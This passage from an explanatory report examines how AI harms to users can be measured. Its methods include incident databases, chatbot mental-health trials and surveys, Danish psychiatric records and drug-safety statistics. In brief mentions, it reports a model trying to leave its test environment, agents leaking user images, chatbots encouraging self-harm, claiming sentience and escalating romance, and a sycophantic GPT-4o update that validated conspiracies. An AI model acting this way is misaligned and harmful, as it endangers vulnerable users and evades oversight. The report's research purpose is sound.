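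The total combines events from real use with events from internal tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Dividing it by the number of users would make no sense, since many of the events involved no user.

A small percentage can produce a large count when there are many tests. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a company ran a million tests like this (an invented number), 1.5% would be 15,000 runs. Twice as many tests would give 30,000, even if the model behaved the same way.

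Searching old logs raises the count further. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents misbehaved 20,000 times in a year and that staff noticed 50 cases at the time, a recording probability of 0.25%. The company then runs a classifier over the stored logs and finds 80% of the episodes. The count rises 320-fold, from 50 to 16,000, but only p has changed in the identity C = E × r × p, because the agents' past behaviour is the same.

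Mills's sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. Part of any growth would come from further searching, so a company that searched thoroughly would look worse than one that barely searched. A wider definition of "problematic" would also raise the total.

Mills infers from the sheer number that the problem is far more complex than the public record suggests. The figures support the view that the public record is very incomplete, but they don't show that misbehaviour had become more frequent. Showing an increase would require knowing the number of runs in each period and using the same search method throughout.

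The lack of known harm is also hard to interpret. It could mean that investigators checked the outside systems involved and found no damage, or that they haven't checked yet. In one recent case, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The company could count the images, but the number doesn't show who saw or copied them, or what happened to the people whose images were leaked.

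## Trials, surveys and health records that observe the people affected

Learning what happens to people after they use an AI system requires observing the people themselves, through experiments, questionnaires or medical records. Researchers have used all three to study chatbots and mental health, so the designs can be compared on one subject.

### Four weeks with an assigned version of ChatGPT

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. They can't do this with usage logs, because users choose how and how much they use a chatbot.

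*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The 981 people who completed it had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each person to daily personal prompts (such as what they were most grateful for), daily non-personal prompts (such as how historical events shaped modern technology) or a free choice of topic. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

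Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives the main regression results, where a plus sign means a higher score. Results in the voice columns are adjusted for daily time with the chatbot.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Longer daily use |
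|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | None reported | +0.03, not statistically significant | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. Loneliness scores averaged 2.22 at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 points is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

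Across all conditions, people ended the month slightly less lonely, and they also socialised slightly less. The trial compared versions of ChatGPT with each other and had no group that went without it. Fang and colleagues therefore can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change, since the time of year might explain both.

The advantage of voice over text also needs careful interpretation. People given the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those given text. That 42% difference is a direct result of the random assignment and probably the trial's firmest finding. But because of it, holding time constant undoes some of the benefit of randomising. Six minutes a day is typical for an engaging-voice user but unusually long for a text user, so text users who spend that long are especially keen and may differ from the voice users in ways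 that affect loneliness. The advantage also shrank as daily use rose, and heavy users of the neutral voice did worse than heavy users of text on socialising and problematic use.

The finding that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent is weaker evidence about cause, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that socialising declined among people who used it more (−0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). ChatGPT may have replaced time with friends, or people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to ChatGPT. Those who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more by the end, perhaps because extreme scores tend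 to move back towards the average.

Phang and colleagues also had many dropouts, as only 39% of the 2,539 people they recruited finished the trial. If any left because they were distressed, the results omit the kind of outcome the trial was designed to detect. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had been chatting for a week, so the starting scores already include any rise in the first few days.

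Other trials do include people without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word-game group, a researcher might have taken any lasting habit among the companion users as a sign of addiction. But this trial had less than a fifth as many participants as the ChatGPT trial.

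### Joining survey answers to usage

Phang and colleagues also linked what ChatGPT users said in a survey to what those same users did. The linkage had four steps:

1. OpenAI picked two groups from the users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time voice feature. A person joined the heavy users by ranking among the top 1,000 for voice messages on any one day. The comparison group was a random sample.
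2. In mid-November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website offered both groups 11 multiple-choice questions. It drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users, and OpenAI stored each response with the user's internal identifier.
3. Automated classifiers labelled the users' voice conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or seeking support. OpenAI kept the labels and the identifier for the study, but not the text.
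4. For each user, the team calculated the share of conversations that carried each label, and used the identifier to match those shares to the survey answers.

About 400 people both answered the survey and held over 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the classifiers covered. All of them were apparently heavy users. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations with emotional content, and they more often expressed affection or sought support.

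Surveys usually rely on people's memory of how much they used a chatbot, and usage logs contain no survey answers. Linking the two pairs each person's measured use with their answers. If the questions had been about harm, the team could have calculated how often users reported it at each level of use. But most of the questions were about how people saw ChatGPT, so the outcome is largely an attitude. The team also ran the survey only once, so the results can't show whether affection for ChatGPT came before or after the emotional conversations.

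The people who answered probably weren't typical users. The pop-up appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT because it upset them would not have seen the pop-up. Differences in willingness to answer can also skew the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of users see ChatGPT as a friend, and that one in ten of them answers, compared with one in twenty other users. People who see ChatGPT as a friend would then make up 18% of respondents, nearly twice their share of users.

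Nonresponse bias is easier to reduce in a survey linked to usage logs than in an ordinary survey, because the company also has logs for the people who ignored the pop-up. It can compare their usage with that of the respondents and give more weight to answers from the types of user who seldom responded. This weighting can't correct for differences that don't show in the logs, such as a recent bereavement.

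Phang and colleagues used the same identifiers to follow about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months. Most users' conversations changed little in how emotional they were, but a small number of users had conversations that grew steadily more emotional. The team could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives had caused the increase.

### Danish psychiatric records

Medical records contain outcomes that a clinician judged and cover people who would never answer a pop-up survey. The psychiatric researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched such records for signs of harm from chatbots, in a study described in Aarhus University's *New research*.

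The study covered all 53,974 people who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched about 10.7 million notes in these people's records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed that those on 38 patients were compatible with harm.

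Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38 patients, suicidality or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The other categories, including mania and obsessions, had fewer than five patients each, and the researchers withheld the exact numbers for privacy. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

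Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, or seven patients in 10,000. The denominator includes patients who never opened a chatbot, so this is not a harm rate per user. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, based on general-population surveys in Germany and the UK and samples of chatbot users in the United States. If that range held for the Danish patients, between 13,500 and 27,000 of them would be users, and between 0.14% and 0.28% of those users would have a recorded case. But those surveys didn't cover psychiatric patients, for whom few such estimates exist.

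The numerator is also uncertain. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Copilot" or "the AI". If the search found one in ten affected patients (an invented proportion), the true number would be 380. The count could also be too high, because the researchers included any case where a chatbot potentially contributed to symptoms. That could include a patient who had delusions about ChatGPT but might have had delusions about something else if chatbots did not exist.

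Mentions of possible harm became more frequent over the period. Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. More patients were presumably using chatbots as well, so the increase doesn't show that the rate of harm rose.

The OECD's incident monitor logged the whole study as one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The entry's summary begins with the 54,000 patients and omits the 38. According to the monitor's explanation of the label, chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish researchers, however, wrote that the notes are no evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how the patients would have fared without a chatbot, and that the study doesn't give an incidence rate.

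*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot supported their delusions. The patient's clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that such cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

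The case report recommends that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what. If a clinic asked every patient and recorded the answer whether or not anything had gone wrong, its records would contain the missing denominator, the number of patients who use chatbots. Researchers could then compare relapses among users and non-users, though they would still have to allow for the possibility that patients turn to chatbots because they are getting worse.

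### Chat histories from people who say they were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) started with people who reported psychological harm and then examined their conversations. They collected 19 chat histories, many from members of a support group, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of the users had already appeared in news stories, and one had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

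The team wrote 28 definitions of things a user or chatbot might do and used a language model to apply them to every message. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers 77.9% of the time. For the two most sensitive categories, two researchers checked every flag by hand. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts, so more than a third of the violence flags were false, even in these extreme histories.

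The histories show the order of events, which a count of incidents can't. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

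Moore and colleagues say in most of their paper that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in one passage they give 17%. They may have confused the 17% with the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence, which was 16.7%. A third would be about 27 of 82 messages, from a handful of people.

None of these percentages describes ordinary users. All 19 histories contain delusions because the team left out any that didn't. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 18 of them, but such claims are a warning sign only if they are less common among equally heavy users who came to no harm. A case-control study would test this by collecting histories from unharmed users who resemble the harmed ones in age, health and hours of use. It could show which chatbot behaviour is associated with harm, but not what share of users are harmed.

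The design does have one clear advantage over the usage logs that companies analyse, in that researchers know the outcome. Journalists had investigated some events in the histories, and separate interviews with many of the participants supported their accounts. The histories also span months, so they can show a delusion growing slowly across hundreds of conversations, which Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* could not. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk usually develops through this slow drift, over days or weeks.

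Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers, along with borderline cases that ended without reported harm. The borderline cases could supply the comparison group that the 19 histories lack.

### What people can report in a survey

A national survey can reach people who never contacted a support group or a psychiatrist, and it has a known denominator, the number of people who answered. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for social companionship. In Britain, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week.

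Survey estimates of how many teenagers use AI for support or companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Among American teenagers, 13% said in one survey that they used generative AI for emotional support, and 52% said in another that they regularly used AI for companionship. In a third, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. This last figure can't be converted into a number of users, because many respondents may know the same user.

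Questions about harm are harder to answer than questions about use. When people are asked whether AI harmed them in the past year, some will have forgotten an event, and others will include one from the year before. This error may be modest for a memorable event like a hospital stay, but large for weeks of poor sleep.

Attribution error is probably the bigger problem, because respondents have to judge what caused an event as well as remember it. A person who sleeps badly and talks to a chatbot at 3 a.m. may blame the chatbot, although the insomnia came first. Someone with a delusion may report that the chatbot helped them discover the truth. Surveys also leave out people who have died.

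For rare harms, false reports could outnumber true ones. Suppose researchers survey 10,000 users about a harm that affects one in 100,000. On average, the sample will include 0.1 people who were harmed. If 0.5% of respondents tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke, the survey will record 50 false cases. A newspaper could then apply that rate to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and report four million victims.

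Researchers can ask respondents about use and well-being separately and then look for a relationship, so that respondents don't have to judge the cause. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions survey data of this kind, which suggest that heavier chatbot use is linked to worse mental health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. Researchers then have to work out the cause themselves, which means ruling out that people who were already isolated sought an AI companion and would have felt worse anyway.

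### Finding a harm that affects one user in 100,000

Trials, surveys and health-record studies have different weaknesses, and none is currently large enough to measure a harm as rare as one in 100,000 users.

| Design | Is exposure known? | Is the outcome seen? | Is there a comparison group? | Could it detect a harm to one user in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT trial (981 people) | Yes, in minutes a day | Yes, by questionnaire | Other versions of ChatGPT only | No, about 0.01 cases expected |
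| Linked survey (about 400 people) | Yes, from logs | Mostly attitudes to ChatGPT | Different levels of use, but no non-users | No, about 0.004 cases expected |
| Danish records (53,974 patients) | Only if a note mentions it | Yes, in clinicians' notes | None | It can find cases, but can't give their rate |
| Donated chat histories (19 people) | Yes, in full | Self-reported, partly corroborated | None | It can find cases, but can't give their rate |
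| National survey (10,000 people, say) | As respondents recall it | As respondents recall it | Non-users, if the survey includes them | No, about 0.1 cases expected |

If the harm affected 1 in 100,000 users, the expected number of cases among the ChatGPT trial's 981 participants would be about 0.01, and there would be a 99% chance of finding none. A trial would need about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Finding no cases among 981 people would be weak reassurance, because by the rule of 3/n it would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 0.3%. Among 800 million users, a rate of 0.3% would mean 2.4 million people harmed.

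Unless the harm never happens without a chatbot, researchers also have to show that it is more common among users than in a comparison group. If p1 is the risk without the chatbot and p2 the risk with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

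| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with the chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | About 490 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | About 2.35 million |
| 9 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | About 14.9 million |

A trial of 1,000 people, split into two groups, can therefore detect a rise in a harm from 1% to 3.7%, but not a much smaller rise. The last row uses the global suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year. If a chatbot caused one extra suicide per 100,000 users, a year-long trial would need almost 30 million people to detect the increase. That is over six times as many as in the row above, where the extra harm is the same size but the baseline is lower.

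The ChatGPT trial could measure loneliness with 981 people because every participant had a loneliness score. A trial of a rare harm would need far more people because few participants would suffer it. The ChatGPT trial's average scores could also hide severe harm to a handful of participants. Phang and colleagues make a similar point about ChatGPT as a whole and urge researchers to focus on the heaviest users. Studying people at higher risk reduces the number of participants needed. If their risk doubled from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 people instead of 4.7 million. But an ethics board would be right to hesitate before assigning people at risk of suicide to a chatbot that might make them worse.

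ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of the larger size, since 4.7 million is about 0.6% of its 800 million users. Phang and colleagues say that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which makes a randomised trial on that scale unlikely. A company could more realistically ask millions of users for permission to link their logs to health records, much as researchers already link vaccination and hospital records. Researchers could then observe rare outcomes and measure exposure, but without random assignment they would have to separate the chatbot's effect from people's reasons for using it.

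## Methods from medicine safety for incomplete reports

Trials of new medicines are too small to reveal a harm that affects one user in 100,000, so regulators keep looking for side effects after a product goes on sale. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects of drugs to the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System. Reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Both systems miss many harms, and neither counts the people who used a product without trouble. Drug regulators have worked around these gaps for decades, and AI researchers could borrow some of their methods.

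### Which products draw an unusual share of one kind of report

Disproportionality analysis compares reports with other reports instead of with users. Regulators use it because voluntary reports come without exposure figures, as *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains. The analyst sorts all reports into four groups:

| | Reports of the harm of interest | Reports of any other harm |
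|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the harm's share of reports in the two rows:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the harm, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

In an invented example, a database holds 1,000 chatbot incidents. Chatbot A accounts for 200 of them, and 30 of those involve encouragement of self-harm. Other chatbots account for the remaining 800, and 40 of those involve encouragement of self-harm.

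PRR = (30/200) / (40/800) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

The share of incidents that involve self-harm is three times as large for chatbot A as for the other chatbots. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.7, so a regulator would have good reason to investigate.

But the ratio doesn't show how often the harm occurs. If chatbot A has 200 million users and the others have 100 million between them, A has 0.15 reported self-harm incidents per million users and the others have 0.4. Chatbot A still has a PRR of 3 because the gap between its rate and the others' is even larger for other kinds of incident.

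The PRR can also change when the amount of self-harm hasn't. If A's owner fixes a privacy fault and the chatbot's other incidents fall from 170 to 70, the ratio doubles to 6. If a lawsuit against a competitor brings another 100 self-harm incidents into the database, the original ratio of 3 falls to 0.96, and the signal disappears.

The method's main advantage is that exposure cancels out. *Comparing Data-mining Algorithms Developed for Longitudinal Observational Databases* (2013) makes this point about the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR that equals (a/b) / (c/d). Some differences in recording probability cancel too. If journalists cover every kind of incident involving chatbot A twice as often, a and b both double. If they cover self-harm twice as often whichever chatbot is involved, a and c both double. The odds ratio stays the same in both cases. It rises if they pay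 extra attention only to self-harm involving chatbot A, as they might after a prominent lawsuit.

This cancellation would help with AIID, where the chance of an incident being recorded probably changes over time. Public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity makes individual incidents less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares incidents with growth in AI use, suggests that familiarity has a much larger effect. If so, the raw count would understate growth in harm, but the odds ratio wouldn't change as long as coverage fell equally for all products and harms.

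Small numbers are a more immediate obstacle. AIID has only 35 incidents from 2025 that name ChatGPT. If every count in the invented example were a tenth as large, the PRR would still be 3, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 12. *SurVigilance* (2025) lists several alternatives to the PRR, including Bayesian methods that pull extreme ratios based on few reports towards 1. The Bayesian methods reduce false alarms but can't make up for missing reports. Another difficulty is that an AIID entry can cover one person or thousands, whereas a drug safety report normally describes one patient.

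### Estimating missing events from the overlap of two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many events are missing from the record altogether. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For two lists of events, with n1 events on the first, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

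Suppose one list has 200 harms, another has 150, and 60 appear on both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 harms, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all harms, the total is 200 / 0.4, or 500. Together the two lists contain 290 different harms, so about 210 would be on neither.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, gives four assumptions behind this formula. The population must not change between the two lists, every member must have the same chance of being listed, the lists must be independent, and the matching between them must be free of mistakes.

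AIID and the OECD's monitor aren't independent, because both rely on news reports. Suppose 1,000 harms occur and 300 reach the news. Each database picks up half of those 300, so each has 150 and they share 75:

N = 150 × 150 / 75 = 300

The formula estimates only the 300 harms that reached the news and misses the other 700. Searching the news more thoroughly wouldn't change that. If each database included 90% of the 300, each would have 270 and they would share 243, so the estimate would still be 300.

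The underestimate gets worse when both databases are more likely to include prominent stories. Suppose each database finds 90% of the 100 best-known cases but only 30% of the other 200. Each still has 150 incidents, but they share 99, and the estimate falls to 227.

Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the databases define incidents slightly differently, that the OECD's monitor includes stories combining several events, and that AIID sometimes puts related events under one title. If an analyst recognised only 50 of the 75 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 300 to 450, which is closer to the true 1,000 only because one error partly offsets another.

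Capture–recapture fails if one list contains the other. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its events from AIID, so m would equal n2, N would equal n1, and AIID would appear to have missed nothing. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, Kolomiiets (2026) planned to use two global compilations to make a capture–recapture estimate for a database of 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents, but dropped the plan because the database already included both. He adds that no statistical model of dependence can make a list independent of a database that contains it.

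When two separate lists are related, epidemiologists often add a third list and model the dependence. Wesson et al. (2022) simulated this approach in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* and warn that the wrong model can give incorrect or even implausible totals. *Recapture or precapture?* reports that standard models can also fail when one source refers cases to another. A similar referral occurs whenever an editor finds a case in one AI database and submits it to another.

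Zens and Sigman (2026) apply the method to better data in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. The Missing Migrants Project recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on this route from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and other civil groups, and media. Their model allows for influence between these groups, such as media reports repeating government press releases.

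The researchers estimate that between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents occurred, so the project recorded 53% to 72% of them. It recorded a larger share of the deaths, 62% to 81%, because large shipwrecks are more likely to be reported. But the researchers learned of every source from the project's own staff, who may not have noted each one, so the estimate depends on how thoroughly the staff noted their sources.

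AIID could similarly sort its sources into press articles, court filings and company disclosures. But the model would still miss harms that nobody linked to AI, because those harms could not appear in any group. Psychiatric notes like those from Denmark would be a more independent second list, since clinicians write them whether or not journalists are interested. However, AIID probably includes few if any of the 38 Danish patients whose notes were compatible with harm. If it included none, m would be zero and the formula would give no estimate.

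### From vaccine reports to a measured rate

A regulator that suspects a side effect can look for it in records of both exposure and outcomes. The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large healthcare organisations. Their records show which members received a vaccine, when they received it, and what illnesses doctors diagnosed afterwards. The FDA built a similar system, Sentinel, after Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring active monitoring of medicines. Sentinel relies heavily on insurance claims, where a prescription claim shows exposure and a hospital claim can show the outcome. In both systems, the organisations keep their own patient records, run a shared analysis program on them and send back the results.

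Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, shows how voluntary reports and linked records can work together. In 2021, doctors described cases in people who had recently received an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. Analyses of VAERS reports then showed that adolescent boys and young men were most affected, but those reports couldn't give the true rate.

In *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, Klein, Lewis and colleagues (2021) measured the rate using Datalink records of 6.2 million people who had received 11.8 million doses. They compared people in the three weeks after a dose with similar people four to six weeks after theirs. Across all ages, myocarditis was not significantly more common in the first three weeks. But among people aged 12 to 39, there were about 6.3 extra cases per million doses in the first week.

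The overall result alone would have hidden the problem, and the voluntary reports had pointed to the right age group. Everyone in the comparison group had also been vaccinated, so differences between people who accept vaccines and people who refuse them couldn't explain the excess.

A model update is the closest thing chatbot use has to a vaccination date. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. With linked health records, researchers could have compared hospital admissions among the same users before, during and after that week. Releasing an update to randomly chosen groups at different times would give a better comparison, because other events in the same week would affect all groups.

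| Requirement | Vaccine Safety Datalink | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A healthcare membership number | A way to match accounts to patients, although some people share accounts or have several |
| Consent | Ethics boards can approve studies without asking each patient | Probably an explicit choice by each user |
| Unit of exposure | One dose on a known date | Weeks or minutes of use, or conversations of a given type |
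| Custodian | Healthcare organisations, which keep their own records | A body that users, hospitals and AI companies would all trust |

Consent may be the hardest requirement, because people who agree to link their chats to their medical records could differ from everyone else. An independent custodian would make agreement easier, because it could match coded identifiers from the company and the hospitals without giving either side the other's records. The company wouldn't have to hand over transcripts. OpenAI, for example, linked its ChatGPT survey to automated labels without keeping the text for the study.

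Such a system would also need records from almost 30 million people, as many as a trial would need, to detect one extra suicide per 100,000 users in a year by comparing users with non-users.

### Reports from a known group of users

Linked health records are slow and expensive to set up. A cheaper option is to collect reports from the users of one system and compare them with what is known about those users as a group. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, and VAERS is one of the systems they modeled it on.

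In their proposal, updated in June 2026, people affected by a particular system report their own experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a government or charity. The company knows most about the system and can change it, but might ignore the results. An outsider can apply pressure, but may know little beyond what people report.

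Dai and colleagues distinguish the kind of system they propose from AIID and the OECD's monitor, which collect news events about any AI system. They also contrast VAERS with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database. The bureau passes each complaint to the company, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns across complaints. As far as they know, no public system like the one they propose is in mainstream use for AI.

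The GPT-4o update shows why Dai and colleagues don't want to leave the reporting of problems to social media. Users posted examples on Twitter that were funny or alarming and easy to reproduce, and OpenAI responded within days. At around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners whose delusions had developed over weeks of ChatGPT use. Dai and colleagues found no similarly decisive response to these accounts. The problem was harder to fix, but they suspect another reason was that Reddit posts and magazine features present individual stories rather than a visible pattern.

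### Testing a group's share of reports against its share of users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for reports of this kind. It checks whether any group, defined by features such as age and sex, sends in more reports than its share of users would suggest. The administrator needs to know each group's share of users, but not what happened to each user.

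Let r be the average harm rate and p the average number of reports per harm, and let rG and pG be the same figures for group G. Then:

share of reports / share of users = (rG × pG) / (r × p)

If every group reports its harms equally readily, pG equals p, and the ratio equals the group's relative risk, rG / r. Dai and colleagues assume only that pG is at most b times p. Then, if the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its relative risk is at least β / b.

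Suppose teenagers are 5% of a chatbot's users but send 15% of the reports (invented figures), so β is 3. If teenagers and their parents report harms at most twice as readily as average, the relative risk is at least 1.5. If they might report up to four times as readily, the minimum falls to 0.75, and teenagers could be safer than the average user.

The test is sequential, which means the administrator can check the results after every report. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly would eventually produce false alarms. This test sets its thresholds so that the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group as over-represented stays below a chosen limit (10% in the study), regardless of the number of groups or checks. If the assumption about b is wrong, that chance may exceed the limit.

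Dai and colleagues first tried the test on the real sequence of VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine. They used national vaccination data to estimate the sizes of 29 age and sex groups. One version of the test, with β set at 2, flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

This result is encouraging because later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each group by multiplying its age group's share by its sex's share, because the official figures didn't break down vaccinations by age and sex together.

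The second trial used real mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated the reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Depending on the settings, the same version of the test needed between about 400 and 16,000 reports on average to flag a group. In every setting, the first group it flagged had, on average, at least 1.65 times the average risk. In one case, where the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report, a faster version flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

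The simulations also show how easily the assumption about reporting can fail. In the three reporting patterns the team tried, the group that reported most readily did so at 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average rate. If b is 2.7 and β is 1.8, the guaranteed relative risk is only 0.67. The test still mostly found groups at higher risk, but its guarantee would not have ruled out lower risk.

An AI company could run the test on teenage users if it knew their share of all users, and an outsider could do the same if the company published that share. Either would learn which groups to investigate first, but to calculate a rate of harm they would also need the probability that a harm is recorded, which is unknown.

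### A hospital with both usage and feedback

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers a case where one organisation has both the reports and the number of uses. AI scribes listen to medical appointments and draft the notes. A large US hospital system let doctors comment on each note inside Abridge's scribe. From June 2024 to October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and left written comments on 467 of them, or 0.93%.

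The team had 390 comments left after removing those that had nothing to do with safety. The largest group, 72 comments or 18.5%, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses or misspelled drug names. Others described diagnoses the scribe had made up, or missing discussions of the risks of surgery. Some of the 390 were less serious complaints about formatting and wording.

Dividing 72 by 50,123 gives 1.4 medication comments per 1,000 appointments. This is a reporting rate, and it depends heavily on a few people. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any written comments, and one of them left 151. If those 55 each had an average number of appointments, they would account for about 5,900 appointments, and their rate would be 12 per 1,000.

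Sleep medicine made up 17.2% of the safety comments, apparently because of one sleep specialist. Dai and colleagues tried limiting each doctor to ten comments, but a sleep medicine group still appeared. They therefore describe their results as signals that problems exist and make no claim about absolute risk. They also note that doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

Investigating each comment can remove false reports. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another scribe, Hyperscribe, whose developers linked 107 comments from about three months to records of their investigations. In some cases, the software had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. In at least one case, data from different patients had become mixed up, and the cause was unclear. But investigating comments can't find errors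 that nobody mentioned.

A hospital could find those by checking a random sample of notes against recordings of the appointments, if it keeps them. Suppose reviewers found medication errors in 15 of 500 notes, or 3% (an invented result, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 4.9%). About 1,500 of the 50,123 notes would then contain one, and the 72 comments would give a recording probability of about 5%. To estimate how many errors the scribe adds, the hospital would also need to check notes that doctors wrote themselves, since some doctors in the study's survey said the scribe reduced mistakes. It could then check the patients' records to see who had received the wrong dose.

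## What reporting laws and disclosure proposals would supply

A hospital can check its AI-written notes because it has the patients' records and perhaps the recordings. Anyone outside the hospital would need a law or the hospital's consent to see the same material. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI harms, but none requires a company to state how many people used the system involved.

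### Serious incidents in the European Union

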